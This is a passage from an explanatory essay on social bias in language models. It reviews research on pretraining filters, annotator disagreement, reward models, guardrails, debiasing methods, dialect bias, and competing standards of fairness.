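Dodge and colleagues recovered the deleted pages and grouped a sample of 100,000 by topic. Only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to have been deleted. The researchers read a small sample of these pages and judged that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

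They also estimated each page's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on tweets. The word list removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. Pages in African American English made up just 0.07 per cent of the finished dataset, and undoing the deletions would have raised that to only about 0.11 per cent. Most of the shortage therefore came from earlier filters, the web itself, or a dialect model that may not work well on long pages.

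### Why one label counts as correct

Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists. The main alternative is a classifier trained on posts that annotators have labelled as toxic or harmless. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect.

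The usual way to train a classifier requires one right answer per example, so developers ask several annotators and take the average or majority view, treating disagreement as error. This is sensible for many tasks. If two people read a number plate one way and a third reads it differently, the third has probably made a mistake. But someone who disagrees with the others about whether a joke is offensive may have understood it perfectly well.

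Hiring more annotators doesn't help to preserve minority opinions when labels are decided by majority vote. Suppose that 30 per cent of people find a certain kind of post toxic. With three annotators per post, the majority will call such posts toxic about 22 per cent of the time. With 25 annotators, that falls below 2 per cent. The larger panel gives a better estimate of the majority's opinion, but the labels then rarely reflect the minority's. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024), one dataset maker complained that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions". Academic reviewers may still take low agreement among annotators as a sign of poor data.

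In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who disagrees about toxicity and why. In one experiment, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second experiment, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

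Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate these dialect posts as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. They also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a popular commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers call this comparison a pilot. A later project, NLPositionality, made similar comparisons with volunteers from many countries.

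A more recent audit, *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025), also found that demographics predicted less than one might think. The researchers trained 38 models on 19 Bengali datasets for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Most of the datasets' developers were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. Of the models, 61 per cent gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24 per cent to female ones, but the audit found no significant link between a model's biases and the backgrounds of its dataset's developers. Nineteen datasets are too few to rule out a link. Still, a company that hires a demographically varied panel without asking what its members believe may not get the variety of views it wanted.

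### Rating answers

After pretraining, developers usually show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

comes close to what the raters chose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In principle, this is where human values enter the system. But developers build a reward model out of an existing language model, which has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text.

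*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured what reward models retain from pretraining. Ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same human preferences.

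The pattern held more widely. Psychologists distinguish "agency" words, about individual achievement, from "communion" words, about relationships. For Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any human rating.

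Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and, with 77,000 comparisons, narrowed only during the first third of training. Offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap with models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method may itself preserve what the original model learned.

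The study shows that two developers can buy the same human judgements and end up rewarding different things. If a filter has already removed most of one group's writing, a modest number of ratings may not make up for it. However, preferring freedom to love is not a social inequality, and one-word answers are a narrow test. The study also doesn't identify which pretraining text caused the difference.

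Reward models also handle some dialects worse than others. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with counterparts in mainstream white English. On average, the reward models matched human preferences 4 per cent less often for the African American Language texts, and they frequently scored these texts below the mainstream versions. Some projects now collect preferences from many more groups, but this does not change what the model learned before anyone rated its responses.

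### Filters and guardrails compared

Once a chatbot is in use, a separate model called a guardrail can block prompts or answers that it classes as unsafe. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails and pretraining filters on the same text from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, selecting sentences that mentioned people's gender or regional origin.

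Two of the four filters were word lists, a list of slurs from Hatebase and a list of sexual vocabulary from Shutterstock that C4's makers had used. The other two were classifiers, the toxicity filter from the Dolma dataset and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model. Each guardrail applies its developers' own list of harms. The table shows, for each group, the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

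| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western European | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
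| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

All three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than mentions of the comparison groups, but among the filters only the sexual word list did so consistently. The paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups is too broad. The slur list and Dolma flagged transgender and Central American mentions less often than mentions of the comparison groups, and two of the guardrails flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men.

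These rates don't describe ordinary text, because the sample clearly leans towards suspect material. Stranisci and colleagues say that at least one filter had flagged every sentence in it. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77 per cent, and they would have to total at least 100. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, no guardrail classified more than about 4 per cent as unsafe. The Central American figures may also reflect where the sentences came from rather than prejudice against the region. Pornographic sites and escort advertisements often use nationality as a label, and the study doesn't report how many of the sentences came from such pages.

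The researchers then asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails flagged. In one example, Dolma flagged a plain description of how doctors examine warts. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information (76 sentences) or expressed a political viewpoint (54).

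Those two percentages can't serve as general error rates. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so at least one system was bound to disagree with the students. Developers also design guardrail models for conversations with a chatbot, not for isolated sentences from the web. Nor can two students represent the public. They agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, which comes to a moderate 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their reasons also conflicted. One advertisement for sexual services drew the objection that it objectified sex workers, while another drew the concern that removing it would leave sex workers unrepresented.

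### The case for filtering

Raw web text is not a fair alternative to filtered data. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites research showing that Common Crawl contains hate speech and that harmful content increases as datasets grow, though it also warns that filtering can make dialect bias worse. Transgender people do not benefit from a model that learns about them mainly from insults and pornography. Christian and colleagues also point to a safety benefit of filtering, citing experiments in which filtering pretraining data reduced the risk from people who try to make a model misbehave.

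Some developers avoid much of the problem by choosing their sources instead of cleaning up the whole web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch project, selected mostly curated and moderated text in the hope of reducing harmful bias. But editors and moderators then decide what is included, and their writing was also the reference text for GPT-3's filter. Bias does vary by source. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab" in C4 as a whole, 4.5 points higher in its *New York Times* articles and no higher in those from Al Jazeera.

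Gururangan and colleagues criticise quality filters but accept that some selection is inevitable, because nobody can collect a random sample of everything people say and write. Leaving web text unfiltered is also a choice, and it favours people who can afford a website or who run a spam farm.

Some filters are still better than others. C4's filter was meant to remove offensive language, and a list that deletes medical advice along with pornography fails by that standard. That flaw can be fixed without settling any argument about neutrality. But no test can establish that preferring encyclopedic prose to a nurse's plain advice is a mistake until someone decides what the model is for.

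## Can the inequality be removed from a trained model?

Developers often discover a bias only after they have built the model. Researchers have tested many ways of reducing bias in a trained model, and whether these methods succeed depends heavily on what "removed" means. A method can bring a model's bias score on one test to zero while the model still treats people differently in a task the test didn't cover.

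### Where developers can intervene

Developers can change the data by deleting passages that stereotype a group, or by adding copies of sentences with the groups swapped, so that an engineer who is "he" in one copy is "she" in the other. Researchers call this swapping counterfactual data augmentation. Developers can also change the training, for example by penalising the model when it gives different scores to two people who differ only in their group. A third option is to edit the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers it converts words into. The option that takes the least work is to prompt the model to avoid stereotypes.

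Most experiments try to correct a finished model, for example by changing the prompt, because only a company with a very large budget can repeat pretraining. These experiments show little about what would happen if a developer had balanced the training text from the start.

### Subtracting gender from a word

The best-known editing method is from 2016. Language software of that period gave each word a fixed list of numbers, called a word embedding, which an algorithm worked out from the words that tended to appear nearby. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied embeddings built from Google News articles, and named their paper after one of the analogies they found: *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*

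Their remedy treats gender as a direction. They took pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracted one list from the other, and extracted the direction that these differences had in common. Call it g, scaled to length one. For any word v, the dot product v·g (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. The debiased word is

v' = v − (v·g)g

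Real embeddings had hundreds of numbers per word, but three are enough to show what happens. Suppose g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and take three words with invented values:

| Word | Original v | v·g | Debiased v' |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.7 | (0.08, −0.06, 0.7) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.24, −0.18, 0.8) |
| engineer | (−0.4, −0.2, −0.6) | −0.4 | (−0.16, 0.12, −0.6) |

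For "nurse", v·g is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 times g leaves a list whose dot product with g is exactly zero, so the word no longer has any bias measured along g. The same goes for the other two words. Bolukbasi and colleagues left words such as "grandmother" alone because gender is part of their meaning, so someone had to decide which words ought to be gendered. Crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the embedding's analogies stereotypical before the treatment and 6 per cent after it.

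But the formula doesn't change the third number in each list, because g has a zero in that position. That number is still high for "nurse" and "receptionist" and low for "engineer". In a real embedding, it might reflect anything that jobs held mostly by women have in common in news articles.

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that real embeddings behave this way. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had an algorithm split them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' gender leanings with 99.9 per cent accuracy before debiasing and 92.5 per cent afterwards, where chance would give 50. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg had picked the most strongly gendered words, so the figures would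 be lower for ordinary vocabulary, but the results clearly show that gender information remained after the embeddings had been set to zero along one direction.

Today's language models compute new numbers for each word in each context, through many layers, instead of using fixed lists like these. Researchers still use the subtraction, but apply it inside those layers.

### Passing the obvious tests

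Post-training is quite good at stopping chatbots from making openly prejudiced statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time.

They then tried an indirect test, adapted from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair social groups with other words. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two group names beside each. The bias score is the share of stereotypical pairings in one category of words plus the share in the other, minus 1. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if every pairing is stereotypical. In one example, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which gives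 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. The models' decisions showed a similar but weaker pattern. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. It tended to assign Ben the management workshop.

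The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "white", which English also pairs with bad and good things for reasons that have little to do with people. The association was smaller when African names replaced the colour words, so the colour words probably exaggerate the racial bias. The results for the names Ben and Julia don't have this problem.

Bai and colleagues ran their main tests in early 2024. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on newer models for 15 of the stereotypes. They ran it with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers.

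| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something besides reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Claude row compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and reasoning cut the score by about 70 per cent. Apsel and Jones also tested words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. More likely, some companies have trained their models to spot social stereotypes and correct for them.

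A high score on the word test is also a poor predictor of what a model will decide. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models medical versions of both tests. For social class, the average association was strong (0.56) but the bias in decisions was small (0.12). For religion, the association was weaker (0.18) and the bias in decisions was larger (0.40). The paper's odds ratios are below 1, so stronger associations went with *fewer* discriminatory choices, although the abstract reports that stronger associations predicted such choices. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers the models' safety training, but a mistake in coding the choices would produce the same pattern.

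### The same words in another dialect

A model can also respond to a person's race when nobody mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed tweets in African American English and in standard American English to 12 versions of five language models, then asked for judgements about the writer. Many of the tweets formed pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

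In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the African American English group and 22.8 per cent of the standard English group. Real courts don't decide cases this way, but nothing in the tweets justified either gap. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

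Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the favorability of the adjectives each model linked to African Americans on a scale from −2 to 2. When a prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained only the dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

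Hofmann and colleagues argue that developers filter and rate text for open racism, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Such examples are also unlikely to appear by accident, because African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). If Hofmann and colleagues are right, human feedback left the bias in place because nobody had tried to remove it.

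Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did try to remove the bias, in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They first confirmed that it persists in Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. Each model rated paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When a model saw both tweets at once, the gaps between their ratings usually grew, by an average of 52 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. This matters because employers compare applicants with one another. The prompts asked about the tweet, not its writer, so a lower rating for "sophistication" may partly describe an informal style, but a lower rating for intelligence is harder to excuse.

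The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for about half the traits. In side-by-side comparisons, it narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The paper is inconsistent about intelligence, which it lists among the gains in its introduction and among the losses in its results. The researchers used Llama's original score for the standard English version as the training target. They say they don't regard standard English as the norm, but they had to pick some target, and another choice would have produced a different model.

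### Cleaner data

Perhaps the repair should start with the training text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) worked on a text collection in which about 72 per cent of gendered words were male. They deleted more than 13,000 stereotyped sentences and added female versions of about 80,000 others, using a language model to check that each new version made sense. This cut the gender imbalance, measured as the distance from an even split, by 63 per cent. Imbalances in age and religion were much harder to reduce. Writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to the story, so few sentences passed the check once the religion was changed, and that imbalance fell by only 7 per cent.

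The team then fine-tuned three models on the text they had cleaned for gender. As a control, which many earlier studies had left out, they also fine-tuned the same models on the uncleaned text. On a test based on Reddit comments, where 0 is ideal, Llama 3.1 8B improved from −4.75 to −1.55 after training on the cleaned text and to −1.16 after training on the uncleaned text, so much of the apparent benefit came from fine-tuning of any kind.

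The cleaned text did have an effect of its own when the models completed sentences about people in various jobs. For stereotypically male jobs, 79 per cent of the gendered words that Llama 3.1 8B produced were male at the start, 80 per cent after it learned from uncleaned text, and 53 per cent after it learned from cleaned text. But for stereotypically female jobs, the cleaned text raised the female share from 71 to 74 per cent. The researchers had added women to the data but no men, and the model wrote more about women in both kinds of job. In the smallest model, a cruder version of the swapping changed the gendered words for stereotypically male jobs from 64 per cent male to 85 per cent female.

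The fine-tuning text contained 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3.1 had already learned from about 15 trillion. So little text is unlikely to have undone everything the model learned in pretraining.

Cleaning seems to work better at keeping a new bias out. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". In the models they later fine-tuned, the odds of a negative sentence were initially 83 per cent higher after "They are" than after "We are". Training on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats raised that figure to 550 per cent. The researchers then deleted every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the tweets and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Both biases ended up at or below their original level, and the favouritism towards "we" almost vanished.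 GPT-2 is small and old, but the experiment shows that selecting data carefully can control a bias.

### Asking the model to be fair

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's gender bias survives when people use it through prompts. In a typical task, the model decides whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a mechanic and a receptionist. For each of 40 occupations, the study measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". In all four models, the gaps in the model's raw predictions and the gaps in its answers to ordinary prompts had a correlation of at least 0.94.

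The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would be a perfect 1 even if a prompt halved every gap. When the researchers made the question multiple choice, the average gap fell by about half for Llama 3 70B, from 22 to 10 percentage points, but only from 29 to 28 for Falcon 40B. The pattern of which jobs the model treats as male persists. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

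Jia and colleagues got better results. Adding a sentence that asked for impartiality lowered GPT-4o's association score by 0.26. It lowered DeepSeek-V3's by 0.24 on average, though the results varied too much for the drop to be statistically significant. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek-V3's answers lowered the score by 0.47 and reduced bias in three quarters of the categories. These are large gains for such simple changes. However, a prompt that lists patients by race and asks for fairness makes it fairly obvious what is being tested, unlike most real prompts.

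### Editing a model and what else changes

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied the 2016 subtraction to ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They tried it at one layer and at the last five, and compared it with a debiasing prompt and with BiasEdit, a method that adjusts some of the model's weights. Their benchmark, StereoSet, offers continuations for sentences such as "My neighbor is Hispanic." One fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is irrelevant. The researchers combined two measures:

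score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

L is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a sensible continuation above the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, and the benchmark treats 50 as unbiased. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit moves S to 50 but makes the model worse at language, so that L falls to 70, the score drops to 70.

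Chand and colleagues ran 160 debiasing experiments, and the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of them. Scores for other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5 per cent of checks, so an edit aimed at racial bias could increase religious bias. They argue that models learn race, religion, gender and profession as overlapping concepts, so changing one always affects the others. This is plausible, but the religion test had only 78 examples, so some of the apparent spillover may be noise. These figures also don't support their conclusion that debiasing made models significantly worse in most runs.

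On stereotypes alone, BiasEdit did much better, lowering S in 72.5 per cent of runs. The prompt lowered it in 45 per cent, and the subtraction in 42.5 per cent at five layers and 35 per cent at one. But BiasEdit was trained on examples from the same benchmark, which probably inflated its result.

Debiasing can also remove useful knowledge from a model. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tests models on paired questions about Japanese life. One pair asks which of two colleagues, Sato and Suzuki, is older. If the question states only that Sato is bad with computers, the right answer is "unknown". If it states that Sato will retire first, the expected answer is Sato. Both inferences rest on patterns in how people write about age, so debiasing that suppresses one may also suppress the other. Across ten models, debiasing reduced accuracy on the cultural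 questions by up to 75 per cent, and larger reductions in bias came with larger losses in accuracy.

### Hiring, and a bias in the other direction

The most encouraging result for editing comes from a 2025 hiring study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks. They had models decide whether to interview applicants and varied the name on each résumé to suggest a different race or gender. In simple tests, a prompt against discrimination removed the bias. The prompt stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points.

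Karvonen and Marks also used directions, finding those that corresponded to race and gender inside several open models. They set the position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had set a word's position to zero. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, with little loss of performance elsewhere. They had worked out the directions from a simple artificial dataset, so the edit wasn't merely fitted to the test.

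*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reduced bias in nearly the opposite way, by making models more sensitive to race. It found that post-trained models often did not represent "black" and "white" as racial terms when the context was ambiguous, and so missed the cue to avoid a stereotype. Both results can be right. Ignoring race helps when two résumés are otherwise identical, but when a list of innocent-looking words invites a stereotype, a model can better avoid it by recognizing the racial terms.

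The gaps in the hiring study all favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men. A historical record of discrimination against these groups would not obviously produce that. Post-training is a plausible cause, since it made GPT-3.5's open descriptions of African Americans much more favourable than GPT-3's, and Bai and colleagues found a similar tilt in favour of gay people. But the hiring study doesn't establish the cause. The companies' descriptions of their culture may have prompted some of the preference, and bias reversal of the kind Rambachan and Roth describe can favour a mistreated group without post-training. A proper test would compare each model before and after post-training on the same résumés.

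A model's biases can run in opposite directions, so debiasing can't treat them as a single quantity to reduce. The same generation of models rated people lower for writing in African American English and favored job applicants with Black-sounding names. A developer who pushed harder against anti-Black bias in general could easily strengthen that hiring preference.

### Are people any easier to correct?

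A biased model might still be an improvement on the person it replaces. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend algorithms on these grounds in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). People who discriminate seldom admit it and may not know they do it. A court can rerun an algorithm with a different name on the application as often as it likes, which it can't do with a recruiter's decision. It can also examine the data, the inputs and the outcome the designers chose to predict. This defence holds only if companies keep these records and the law gives outsiders access to them.

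Mullainathan has compared two of his own studies to argue that bias is easier to correct in algorithms than in people. In one, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls than those with Black-sounding names. The study exposed discrimination but offered no way to correct the people responsible. In the other, the hospital algorithm study, changing the label removed most of the measured bias.

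Efforts to retrain people have a weak record. Calvin Lai and colleagues reported in 2016 that nine brief exercises all lowered people's scores on a timed test of racial associations, but none of the effects lasted more than a few days.

The defence applies better to the hospital algorithm than to a chatbot. That algorithm predicted one number from a known set of records, so researchers could see that cost was the wrong target. A chatbot has no single target, and most companies keep its training data secret. Karvonen and Marks also found that the models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias in their decisions. Outsiders can still test a chatbot's behaviour far more thoroughly than a person's, because it can answer many more questions. Bai and colleagues used 33,000 prompts. But outsiders often can't fix the problems they find. A prejudiced recruiter affects one firm, while thousands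 of firms may use the same model and share both its flaws and any repair.

### What would make removal impossible

These studies worked on finished models, mostly small ones, and often on one kind of bias at a time. None of them balanced a large model's pretraining text and retrained it from scratch. Their failures are a good reason to distrust a company that announces, after a single test, that it has debiased its chatbot, but they don't show that no method could work. Similarly, human feedback has failed to fix dialect bias, but feedback designed for that purpose might succeed.

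If "removal" means that gender can no longer be inferred from a model's information about people, no method can achieve it while keeping the information about their jobs. Suppose a model has information on 100 nurses, 90 of them women, and 100 engineers, 20 of them women. Someone who guesses "woman" every time will be right 55 per cent of the time. Someone who can tell the nurses from the engineers can guess "woman" for nurses and "man" for engineers, and will be right 85 per cent of the time. No edit can prevent this unless it also stops the model from distinguishing the two jobs. As long as work is divided by gender, a model that contains information about work also contains information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg found much the same thing in their clusters.

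Removal in a narrower sense is possible, and can sometimes be proved. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that an edit can hide a concept from every linear classifier, meaning any program that only adds up weighted numbers. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was not linear, so it might still have detected the concept after such an edit. But an employer needs a model that gives the same résumé the same rating whoever's name is on it, even if the model can still guess the applicant's gender. Karvonen and Marks came within 2.5 percentage points of that.

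## Should an unbiased model match the world as it is or as it should be?

An employer who wants a model to give the same résumé the same rating, whoever's name is on it, has already picked a standard of fairness, which is that the model should compare the résumés and ignore the circumstances behind them. A critic might reply that the résumés themselves reflect unfairness, because one applicant went to worse schools and had fewer chances of a first job. The employer and the critic can agree on every fact about the applicants and the model and still disagree about whether the model is biased.

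### Biased relative to what?

A claim that a model is biased is incomplete unless it names the standard the model is judged against, and researchers often don't name one. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI, published over ten years at four leading venues, and found that 155 of them, or 82 per cent, had no working definition of bias. Those papers contained mathematical measures but did not explain why the gap they measured was a bias and not just a difference. More than half of them came out in the five years before the review, although it gives two different counts of these recent papers. The search was also incomplete, since it covered only the first 250 Google Scholar results for two of the venues. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had made much the same complaint in 2020, after reviewing 146 papers on language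 technology.

A measure of bias needs a justification because the same gap can be harmless in one case and harmful in another. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, define bias as a violation of a "symmetry standard", which is an expectation that two things will be alike in some respect. A language model violates a symmetry between "male" and "female" if it links "prostate" or "doctor" more strongly with "male". The mathematics is the same for both words, but Waters and Honenberger accept the asymmetry for "prostate" because of anatomy and reject the one for "doctor" because of a view about women's place in medicine.

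They also consider a loan model trained on American repayment records from 1931 to 2023, a period that includes decades of financial discrimination against women and people who weren't white. They would accept the bias in these records if the model were meant to describe the past, but think it may be unfair if the model is meant to predict the future. This distinction helps when old records don't accurately predict whether today's borrowers will repay, but not when the lender's predictions are correct.

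### The accurate lender

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority than for the majority. The gap disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination at school, at work and in housing has made members of the minority less likely to repay on average. The algorithm estimates their chances of repaying accurately, and its decisions widen the wealth gap between the groups.

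One view is that the algorithm isn't biased, because it is right about the only thing the bank asked it to estimate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes a distinction that supports this view, between gaps that come from features relevant to the task and "residual" bias, where a model ranks members of one group below other people with identical features. The bank's algorithm has no residual bias.

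The opposite view is that the algorithm is biased because it turns earlier injustice into new disadvantage. On this view, comparing people with equal incomes leaves out the discrimination that critics object to, because discrimination is part of the reason the groups' incomes differ.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that public bodies should not impose the second verdict. A regulator, ethics committee or campaign that calls an algorithm biased is in effect demanding that somebody change it. They think such demands are acceptable only if nobody could reasonably disagree, because otherwise making them coerces people who are moral equals. Most definitions of algorithmic bias, they say, assume that inequality is bad in itself and that adding to an unjust situation is always wrong. Reasonable people reject both assumptions. Some think justice requires only that everyone has enough, whatever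 the gaps above that level. And Taylor Swift probably benefits from prejudices about race and looks, so her ticket sales add to unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets.

Their own definition is much narrower. An algorithm is biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, if using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and if nobody could reasonably deny that its users neglected their responsibilities. Suppose trained staff detect 90 per cent of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm that detects 97 per cent of cases in one ethnic group and 100 per cent in everyone else is not biased on this definition, even though it creates a gap. It would be biased if it detected only 89 per cent in the first group, because doctors who relied on it would be giving those patients less than the normal standard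 of care. The accurate lender probably isn't biased on this definition, since nothing in the example suggests its predictions are less accurate for the minority.

This is a strong argument against a regulator who treats every gap as proof of wrongdoing, but it is less convincing as a neutral way to settle disputes. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that the least demanding reasonable theory prevails whenever reasonable people disagree, which burdens the people the gap disadvantages. The result also depends on who counts as reasonable. They exclude libertarians who see nothing wrong with an employer who discriminates by race, and they point out that other libertarians would object to inequalities that result from slavery. A bank could still adopt a stricter standard for itself, because they exempt a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use.

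### Two assumptions about what data show

A college may care about its applicants' potential, but it can only see their grades and test scores. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the qualities that matter for a decision the "construct space" and the available measurements the "observed space". Nobody can see the construct space directly, so the college has to assume something about how the two are related.

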